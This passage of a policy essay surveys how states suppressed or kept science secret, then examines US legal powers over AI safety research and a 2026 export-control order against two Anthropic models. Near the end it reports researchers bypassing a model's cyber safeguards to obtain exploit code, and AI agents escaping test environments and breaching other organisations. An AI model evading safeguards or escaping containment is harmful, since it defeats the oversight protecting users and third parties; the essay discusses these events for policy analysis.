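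In 1937 the weekly newspaper of the SS attacked Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, as a "White Jew". The aeronautical researcher Ludwig Prandtl appealed to the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, who told Heisenberg in July 1938 that he had stopped the attacks. German chemists discovered nuclear fission five months later. German officials therefore gave modern physics some protection before anyone could have promised them an atomic bomb, which makes it less certain that Soviet physics needed the prospect of a bomb to gain protection.

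The Nazi regime tolerated the theories but not all the people who had created them. In 1938 Heisenberg wrote that Pascual Jordan had contributed as much to quantum mechanics as Max Born, but that the German Physical Society could not at present give Born its medal for theoretical physics. Born was of Jewish descent and had emigrated. Jordan, an enthusiastic Nazi, later shared the medal. The society asked its remaining Jewish members to resign in 1938, under pressure from the education ministry and from some younger physicists who were Nazis but did not support "German physics".

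Lenard and Stark still did some damage. In 1942 the society's president, Carl Ramsauer, complained to the government that Germany had fallen behind America, that theoretical physics was losing ground and that some professorships had gone to weak candidates. He wanted more support and so had a reason to exaggerate, but he is unlikely to have invented the complaint about professorships.

### Sociology in China

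When the Communist Party took power in China in 1949, most sociologists stayed because they expected a government that planned society to need them. The party abolished sociology in 1952. According to the encyclopedia article *China Studies*, the party did not want a rival to Marxism and was copying the Soviet Union, where Stalin had banned sociology as a "bourgeois pseudo-science". Understanding Society's *Sociology in China* (2010) describes a fear that social research would lead to calls for a different political system.

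In 1956 and 1957 the Chinese Communist Party briefly encouraged open debate, and Fei Xiaotong, known for his studies of village life, argued with several colleagues that sociology could help a socialist country. The party soon branded many of them "rightists", and they disappeared from public life. Parts of the discipline survived under other names. Fei reappeared in 1972 as an ethnologist, which allowed him to study ethnic minorities but not the Han Chinese, 94% of the population. Psychologists did better, because their subject now counted as a natural science. Foreign sociologists could not do research in China, so they relied on newspapers, radio broadcasts and interviews with refugees in Hong Kong. Their estimates of the country's population were typically uncertain by 100 million people.

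China's leaders restored sociology in 1979, three years after Mao's death, because they faced social problems that they had long ignored. Some of the old sociologists were still alive to lead the field, and the government recruited people from related subjects or ordered them to switch. The field revived quickly, but Tsinghua University's *Department Of Sociology* dates the formal return of its department to 2000. *The Politics of Rebuilding Chinese Sociology in 1980s* finds that sociologists adopted questionnaires and statistics at the expense of qualitative research as they tried to make their work useful and regain legitimacy. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, some party conservatives attacked the subject much as they had in 1952, and several departments could not enrol students for a time.

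### Would courts and private funders have helped?

In the Soviet Union and Mao's China, the state employed almost every scientist, appointed the professors, controlled the journals and paid for the research. A minister could therefore close a discipline by writing to the universities. A dismissed geneticist could not sue, move to a private university or apply to a charity for funding.

Having a single employer for scientists made such bans possible but not inevitable. Most Eastern Bloc governments required universities to teach Lysenko's biology, but almost no scientists in East Germany supported it, perhaps partly because they could still leave for the West. Rival institutions within one state also gave scientists some protection. Soviet geneticists set up laboratories inside physics institutes in 1956 and 1957, while Lysenko still had influence with Khrushchev. Stark failed partly because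 other powerful Nazis did not want him to succeed.

Germany in 1933 had courts, private companies and a strong tradition of academic self-government, but none of these prevented the dismissals. The government had just gained the power to make laws without parliament, and it used that power to legalize the dismissals. Some physicists could work in industry, but companies had little use for most of Göttingen's pure mathematicians. For many of the dismissed, the main alternative employers were abroad.

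A government bound by independent courts would find it very hard to repeat what the Soviet Union did to genetics. President Bush could deny federal money to most stem-cell research, but he could not order Harvard to dismiss its biologists or destroy their textbooks, and Harvard raised private money to continue. The German dismissals are a more useful warning for such countries. The students Waldinger studied did worse because their professors had gone, and losing good researchers to visa refusals or cancelled grants would presumably have a similar effect, though few democratic governments have removed 15% of their university researchers in two years. The campaign against cybernetics is also relevant because people guessed what the authorities wanted and acted without a dictator's orders.

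Private funders protect a field only if they can supply what its researchers need. A mathematician needs a salary and a library, which many institutions can provide. A researcher who studies frontier AI models also needs access to them, and only a few companies can grant that.

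## What happened when states kept research secret?

Governments can let research continue but keep the results from most people. In the United States the main legal method is classification, which restricts information to people with a security clearance. Governments have used classification and several milder methods on nuclear physics, cryptography and the study of dangerous viruses. These methods usually delayed others by between a few months and a few years. Secrecy worked best when scientists supported it and nobody abroad was close to the same result.

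### Physicists censor themselves

Physicists, not officials, made the first attempt to keep nuclear research secret. In January 1939 they learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realized that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. He asked his colleagues to stop publishing. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", though he later agreed to accept a majority decision. Szilard and his friends won over prominent British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American journal. They proposed that scientists submit papers as usual, to prove who had been first,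 and that journals delay printing them.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join an agreement to keep fission research secret. They had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, they doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. A misleading American press release had also convinced them that the secret was out. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

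The American government showed little interest in secrecy even after war began in Europe. When Szilard raised the subject with its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. By June, with German troops overrunning France, they were willing to do so. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and showed the others only to a few researchers. Breit promised the authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date.

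The scientists withheld at least two results that might have helped Germany. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use cheap graphite to slow neutrons down. German physicists mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because they expected it to cost less, which makes the benefit of secrecy less certain. In the other withheld paper, Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, whose nuclei could also split. According to Weart, Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb.

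On 15 June 1940, the Physical Review nevertheless published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that described the first step towards plutonium. They were studying new elements and had not noticed the connection with bombs. A voluntary system depends on somebody recognising the danger before publication, so it can easily miss such a paper.

The lack of papers was also a clue to the secret work. TIME reported that there was so little non-secret research early in the war that the Physical Review came out once a month instead of twice. BioEd Online writes that the disappearance of fission papers "could only mean one thing", an American bomb. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew that conclusion in 1942 and wrote to Stalin.

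When the army took over the American atomic bomb project, it told each worker only what the job required. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American classification system, that this rule significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to a nuclear accident at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge. The rule did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, from giving the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet project, thinks that without spies the Soviet Union would not have tested a bomb until 1951 or 1952.

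The discoverers of plutonium submitted their papers to the Physical Review in early 1941, but the journal did not publish them until April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) quotes letters from that spring in which the journal's editor asked whether publication was wise. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, replied that more delay would do "actual harm" to research, but he wanted the editor to check with others first because of the "spy scare hysteria". The discoverers still received credit for their work, and two of them, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

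### Born secret

In 1946, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep in peacetime. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have restricted only technical information and left basic science unrestricted. Legislators found the two hard to separate, and news of Soviet spying made them more cautious. The final act restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power.

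Under the "born secret" rule, nuclear information that fits the definition in the Atomic Energy Act is secret from the moment it exists, and officials decide only whether to release it. Other kinds of information become secret only when an official decides they need protection. As Quist explains, the rule applies even to private citizens who have never worked for the government or seen its documents. Congress kept the rule when it rewrote the act in 1954 to let companies into nuclear power.

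In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of Scientific American burned and passages deleted from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine's editor said the deleted passages were already public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut Britain off from American nuclear research, although British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the United States did without most British help until the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958.

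The main legal test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, set out to show that nuclear secrecy mostly kept the public out of debates on weapons policy. He read encyclopedias and other open sources, toured weapons factories, interviewed scientists, and worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. When The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, the government asked a federal court to forbid it. Such an order, called a prior restraint, stops publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts almost never allow one.

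The government argued that Morland's article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act even if he had found all of it in public sources. Judge Robert Warren disliked censorship but granted the order in March. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The secret came out while the case was still in court. A researcher found a report with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection printed it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The Progressive published Morland's article in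 November, about half a year late.

By suing, the government drew attention to an obscure magazine and confirmed that Morland was broadly right. But no evidence has emerged that his article helped anybody build a bomb. Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by then, and any other country would first have needed a working atomic bomb and scarce materials. The case ended before an appeal court ruled, so it is still unclear whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work.

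### The price of wartime patent secrecy

The economist Daniel Gross used the wartime patent system to study the effects of secrecy. It provides a better test than the bomb project, which can't be rerun without secrecy for comparison. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and suspend the application. An inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and there was no appeal. The office issued over 11,000 of these orders, covering about one application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber.

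Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how secrecy affected follow-on invention by comparing patents kept secret for different lengths of time. Simply comparing secret patents with others would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had typically been secret for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross measured follow-on invention by counting how often patents granted up to 1979 cited the earlier ones. He compared each secret patent with others from the same year and technical field, then checked whether secret patents filed early in the war did worse by this comparison than those filed late. He left out the atomic bomb patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

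Across all the patents, longer secrecy had no clear effect on whether later inventors built on them. But it did reduce citations to patents from firms and inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Government contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with other military suppliers, which may explain why longer secrecy didn't reduce citations to their patents.

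Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and the gap faded after that. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

Some companies changed direction for a long time, perhaps permanently. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a technical field were still less likely to patent in that field in the late 1950s. Small firms and those without a government customer reacted most strongly. Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms that had first appeared in patents. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents.

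These costs could be larger or smaller than they appear. Patents only began to list citations in 1947, so the study misses follow-on inventions from before then. A firm that stopped patenting may also have kept inventing in secret.

Gross tested whether the orders kept inventions out of public view by tracking words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from ordinary patents. In 1945, use of the secret-patent words jumped and stayed high. He takes this as evidence that the policy worked. It is good evidence that the public did not read about these inventions, but the military was also classifying much of the same technology, so the patent orders were only part of the reason. A count of words in American books also cannot show what foreign governments knew. Soviet agents obtained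 the proximity fuse, a radio device that explodes a shell near its target, before the war ended.

Congress made patent secrecy permanent in 1951. From the late 1950s until the late 1970s, between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were in force most of the time, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified and that inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945. One company that made radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap by 1970. The Air Force expected to pay around $650,000 to destroy its waste tiles and decided to declassify them. The secrecy order on the patent application lasted another four and a half years.

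### Cryptographers outside the intelligence agencies

Until the 1970s most research on codes took place inside intelligence agencies, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA). To exchange coded messages, sender and receiver first had to share a secret key, which was impractical for strangers on a computer network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution, public-key cryptography. The receiver publishes one key, which others use to code messages, and keeps a second, related key secret to decode them. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, called RSA. It works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but would take impossibly long to recover them from the product.

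Researchers at the British agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography before anyone outside the agency published it. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found the method that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Secrecy did not delay the public discovery by much, since outsiders repeated the work within about six years without any hint of it. GCHQ made little use of the idea, partly because computers were still too slow. American companies built an industry on it, and Ellis reportedly told Diffie that the outsiders had done far more with it than GCHQ had.

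The new public research alarmed NSA staff. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body that published much of this work. He warned that sharing papers on encryption with foreigners might break the law on arms exports, which treated encryption as a weapon. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the NSA had not told him to. Universities still took the letter seriously. MIT delayed sending out copies of the RSA paper, which thousands of people had requested after reading about it in Scientific American. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself after Stanford's lawyers advised that the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

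In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device. His work was unclassified, and the National Science Foundation had paid for it. The order forbade him to discuss his invention. After the university's chancellor protested publicly, the government withdrew the order within about two months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later called the order a mistake.

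Inman then tried persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the author would decide whether to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage people from entering the field. Some researchers took part, many ignored the scheme, and it faded during the 1980s. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on new encryption methods by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. Someone with a copy passed it to an activist, who posted it on the internet.

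The government relied on export law for longer. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rules stopped him from teaching or publishing his work, and a district judge agreed that computer code is a form of speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel upheld her decision in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government loosened the rules before they could, and the case ended without a final answer. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which considers the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, points out that the decision in Bernstein's case does not bind other courts.

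US export controls did not stop strong encryption from leaving the country. Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Because the rules restricted software but not printed books, his supporters later published the code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it.

The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products. American companies sold versions with weaker encryption abroad, and in 1995 a French student broke the encryption in the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. Many websites still supported the weaker encryption long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using it.

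### Flu viruses that spread between ferrets

Biologists rarely do classified research, and the American government has mostly tried to control dangerous biology through the scientists it funds. H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two groups with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread this way in nature and which genetic changes to watch for.

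In December 2011 the government's advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals Science and Nature to publish the conclusions without the methods or the exact mutations. It had never before asked scientists to withhold results. The board thought somebody could use the details to make a dangerous virus. Many flu researchers replied that laboratories in Asia, where the virus was circulating, needed the same details to recognise a dangerous strain. Officials wanted to give the full papers to people with a good reason to see them, but could not find a workable way to decide who qualified.

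Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September, and scientists at several institutions had seen the papers. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and Fouchier made it clearer that the ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. In March the American board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to Science. Both papers had appeared in full by June, after the dispute had delayed them by about half a year. Flu researchers also planned a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which lasted a year.

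Withholding a paper can prevent others from copying an experiment, but the laboratory that runs it can still have an accident. In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The same year, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments, argued that they had ignored the safety measures in laboratories like his and that the real risk was far lower.

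The pause stopped 21 projects. Some were a poor fit for the policy, such as attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs. The NIH later exempted ten of the 21. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years. Neither the pause nor the review applied to work without federal funding, and other countries did not have to follow them.

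The COVID-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began with a laboratory accident, made the subject far more political. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considers inadequate. He also paused such research in the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for life-science research for up to five years. The order came one day before a stricter review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect, and it gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The office missed the deadline. Nature reported that the NIH meanwhile suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Scientists complained that the order's definition was too broad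 for them to know which experiments it covered, which may lead cautious laboratories to drop work the order was not meant to forbid.

### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

The most thorough American study of scientific secrecy grew out of an argument about the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s defence officials believed that Soviet agents were collecting useful technology at American universities and conferences. In August 1982 the Defense Department's objections led researchers to withdraw more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego, some just before it opened.

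The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), came from a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses were serious, but most of the losses came from equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade. Nobody could show the panel a case in which open scientific communication had directly caused serious damage to national security.

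That finding doesn't prove that open research was harmless, because a country that learns from a published paper leaves little evidence. The National Academies panel also gave a reason to expect the damage to be small, which is that people can rarely learn how to manufacture anything from published science. Manufacturing takes know-how, which usually comes from months of work beside people who have it. An engineer visiting a microelectronics laboratory might therefore learn more of military value than anyone could from its papers. The panel expected the risk from such visits to grow as universities moved closer to industrial work.

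The 1982 report *Scientific Communication and National Security* recommended no restrictions on any area of university research unless the technology met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The technology needed a direct military use, or both civilian and military uses that involved production methods. The Soviet Union had to stand to gain a significant military benefit soon, and the information had to be unavailable from countries with weaker controls. The report also said officials should consider classifying government-funded research that would clearly lead to military products soon.

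The panel accepted milder restrictions for a few "gray areas". A funding contract could bar citizens of certain countries from a project, or require researchers to send a manuscript to the government when they sent it to a journal. Officials would have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel wanted the government to keep a record of every such restriction. It also thought the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers was unlikely to suit other fields.

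The panel argued more broadly that the United States would gain more from staying ahead ("security by accomplishment") than from secrecy. Open publication exposes errors, attracts good students and helps companies use new science. The panel's example was the transistor, whose inventors freely shared what they knew in the early 1950s and helped American electronics dominate the world. The panel did not try to estimate how much faster science moves without controls, so its argument rests mainly on experience and examples.

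President Reagan settled the question in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it must make that decision before awarding the grant. The directive left out the 60-day reviews that the Corson panel had proposed as a compromise.

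Officials who want to restrict a project must therefore use a formal system with known rules, and most universities refuse classified work on campus. This makes it harder for the government to restrict research, which may be why many scientists liked the policy. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in Physics Today, called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was more suspicious and warned of a loophole. The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and those include the export laws that Meyer had cited in his letter to the engineers.

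The directive also left officials with few options when research looked dangerous only after it was finished. Neither flu laboratory had done classified work in 2011, and one of them was in the Netherlands. The American government could ask the scientists and journals to leave out the details, but it had no ready way to compel them to do so.

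## What legal powers can limit who does AI safety research and what they publish?

No US federal law specifically restricts the publication of AI safety research, so officials who want to hold back a piece of it have to use laws written for government secrets, contracts, patents and exports. Officials were in much the same position with the flu papers in 2011. Most of the laws they can use apply only to people with some tie to the government. Export controls also apply to companies and universities without one, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to cut off access to two of the most capable AI models.

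### Secrets, contracts and patents

An official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, and only if its release would be likely to damage national security. The executive order that has set these rules since 2009 also forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The rules therefore cover a CAISI employee who tests a model in a secure room, and an academic with a clearance who joins her, but not a professor who runs the same test at a university with private money, even if he gets the same result. Nuclear weapons are an exception, and the born-secret rule could apply to the professor's notes if he got a model to produce real design details.

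Anybody can ask an agency to declassify a document or sue for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges usually accept the agency's view of what is dangerous. Leaking a secret can be a crime. Mark and Scher explain that agencies often discipline leakers quietly because a trial might expose more secrets. A newspaper that obtains a secret report is in a stronger legal position than the official who leaked it. In 1971 the New York Times began printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The secrecy markings did not by themselves stop the newspaper, so the government had to ask the courts to block publication, and the Supreme Court refused.

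Contracts can also restrict unclassified work, but only for those who sign them. A standard Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release information about a project without approval, unless the department has agreed in writing that the project is fundamental research. Courts have been stricter with former intelligence officers than with universities. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had not submitted it for review, although the government did not claim that it contained secrets. In 1991 Stanford University challenged a clause in an NIH contract for artificial heart research that let an official block the publication of preliminary results, and a federal judge found the clause unconstitutional. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, so a university is safer refusing such a clause than signing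 it and suing later.

The First Amendment limits only the government, but many safety researchers get their access to models from companies. A researcher who has promised a company to keep a result confidential can't use the First Amendment to get out of the promise.

Patent secrecy orders matter least, because researchers seldom try to patent an evaluation. An order is more likely to affect someone who invents a way to protect a model from theft. The government can impose one on anyone who applies for an American patent, if a defence agency decides that publishing the invention would harm national security. An order lasts a year and officials can renew it, but the inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary or claim compensation.

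### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. An exporter may need a licence because the item is on a public list or because the bureau has sent the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule.

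Under the deemed-export rule, a company or university can need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign colleague, unless that colleague is a permanent resident. The exemption for fundamental research covers only the results, not any controlled technology that scientists need to do the work. If a company lent a university the weights of an unreleased model, and those weights were export-controlled, the university could publish its paper freely, but a doctoral student from India would need a licence to work with the weights. If the contract lets the sponsor block publication on security grounds, the research no longer counts as fundamental, and the results lose the exemption too.

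The weights of frontier models are not currently on the public list. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added some of them, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The controls do not cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download.

Export controls are unusually hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted them from most of the law that lets people sue over arbitrary agency decisions, so a challenger usually has to show that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

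### A new law for AI secrets

Mark and Scher consider two laws that would go much further. One would require a company to get government approval before training a powerful model, releasing its weights or selling access to it. The other would copy the Atomic Energy Act by letting agencies classify AI research even when it is done outside government. This second law would apply to researchers because of their subject, regardless of what they had signed or who had paid them. Mark and Scher both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they describe both policies as sound.

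They think only Congress could create either system. The Supreme Court has held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and none of the existing laws clearly gives an agency that authority over AI. They also doubt that ordinary rule-making could keep up with the technology.

Defining which AI research must be secret would be difficult. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to the material for a nuclear bomb and new algorithms to nuclear science, but legislators in 1946 found it hard to separate nuclear weapons from basic physics. A law on methods for making models more capable could easily cover safety methods such as training with human feedback.

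### What the First Amendment protects

Whether such laws would survive in court depends partly on what counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic papers, and probably company research too, though perhaps less strongly. They expect protection for training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them in code that other people can read. They think text that a person produces with a model would count as that person's speech. They doubt that the model's weights would count as speech, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't exchange ideas by discussing billions of individual numbers.

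For this distinction they rely on Daniel Bernstein's case over his encryption program, which was about source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The appeals court left open whether object code, the version that a computer runs, is speech, though they write that it refused to treat object code as speech. In 2001 a different appeals court found, in a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, that even object code can be speech because experienced programmers can read it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, but safety researchers sometimes train a model to have a particular flaw and publish its weights so that others can check the finding. This is much closer to Bernstein's academic use than selling a chatbot is.

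The legal test also depends on the kind of restriction. Mark and Scher think that blocking a paper under a classification law would be a classic prior restraint, like the order against The Progressive. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. That test is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest, because it comes from an opinion by two justices in the Pentagon Papers case, not from the court's ruling. In 2025 they doubted that the government could meet it for AI, since nobody had yet demonstrated any destruction. Anthropic has since admitted that its AI agents escaped test environments and breached other organisations. This makes the danger less speculative, but the harm is still far less than a hydrogen bomb can cause.

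A licensing system for models would face an easier test. If the models count as speech, the government would need clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and it would have to prove that any refusal was justified. A court would be stricter if it thought officials were licensing a model's output rather than controlling its capabilities. Mark and Scher find support in a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. They argue that releasing a dangerous model would help such groups too. The comparison is weak for published research, because the court stressed that the ban covered only help given in coordination with a terrorist group and left people free to say what they liked independently. A scientist who posts a paper or a model for everyone is not coordinating with anybody.

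More recent decisions favour the government where it regulates what software does. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024) summarises a computer scientist's challenge to the law against breaking digital locks. Green argued that the law was a prior restraint and far too broad. The district court dismissed those arguments but let him contest how the law applied to his own work. In 2024, the appeals court agreed that his challenge to the law as a whole failed.

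Mark and Scher are therefore probably right that courts would accept some licensing of models and resist most classification of papers. The difficult cases for safety researchers lie between these two, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. A researcher can print the prompt in a paper as ordinary English text, and anyone who copies it can then use it against the model.

### The order of 12 June 2026

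Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not explain what the danger was.

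The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

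The cause was a safety finding by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit.

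Outsiders could not judge between the two accounts because the Amazon paper was unpublished. Anthropic had shown it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Microsoft's rewards programme for reporting bugs, and iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that she joined the protest against the order. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. Early reports counted 30 to 42 signatories from companies and universities, and SecurityWeek later counted more than 100. The letter argued that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many signatories did the same work with other models.

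The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it banned foreigners of every nationality. Even a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute needed a licence. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the procedure that this power requires. They also asked about the evidence and whether other companies' models could do the same things.

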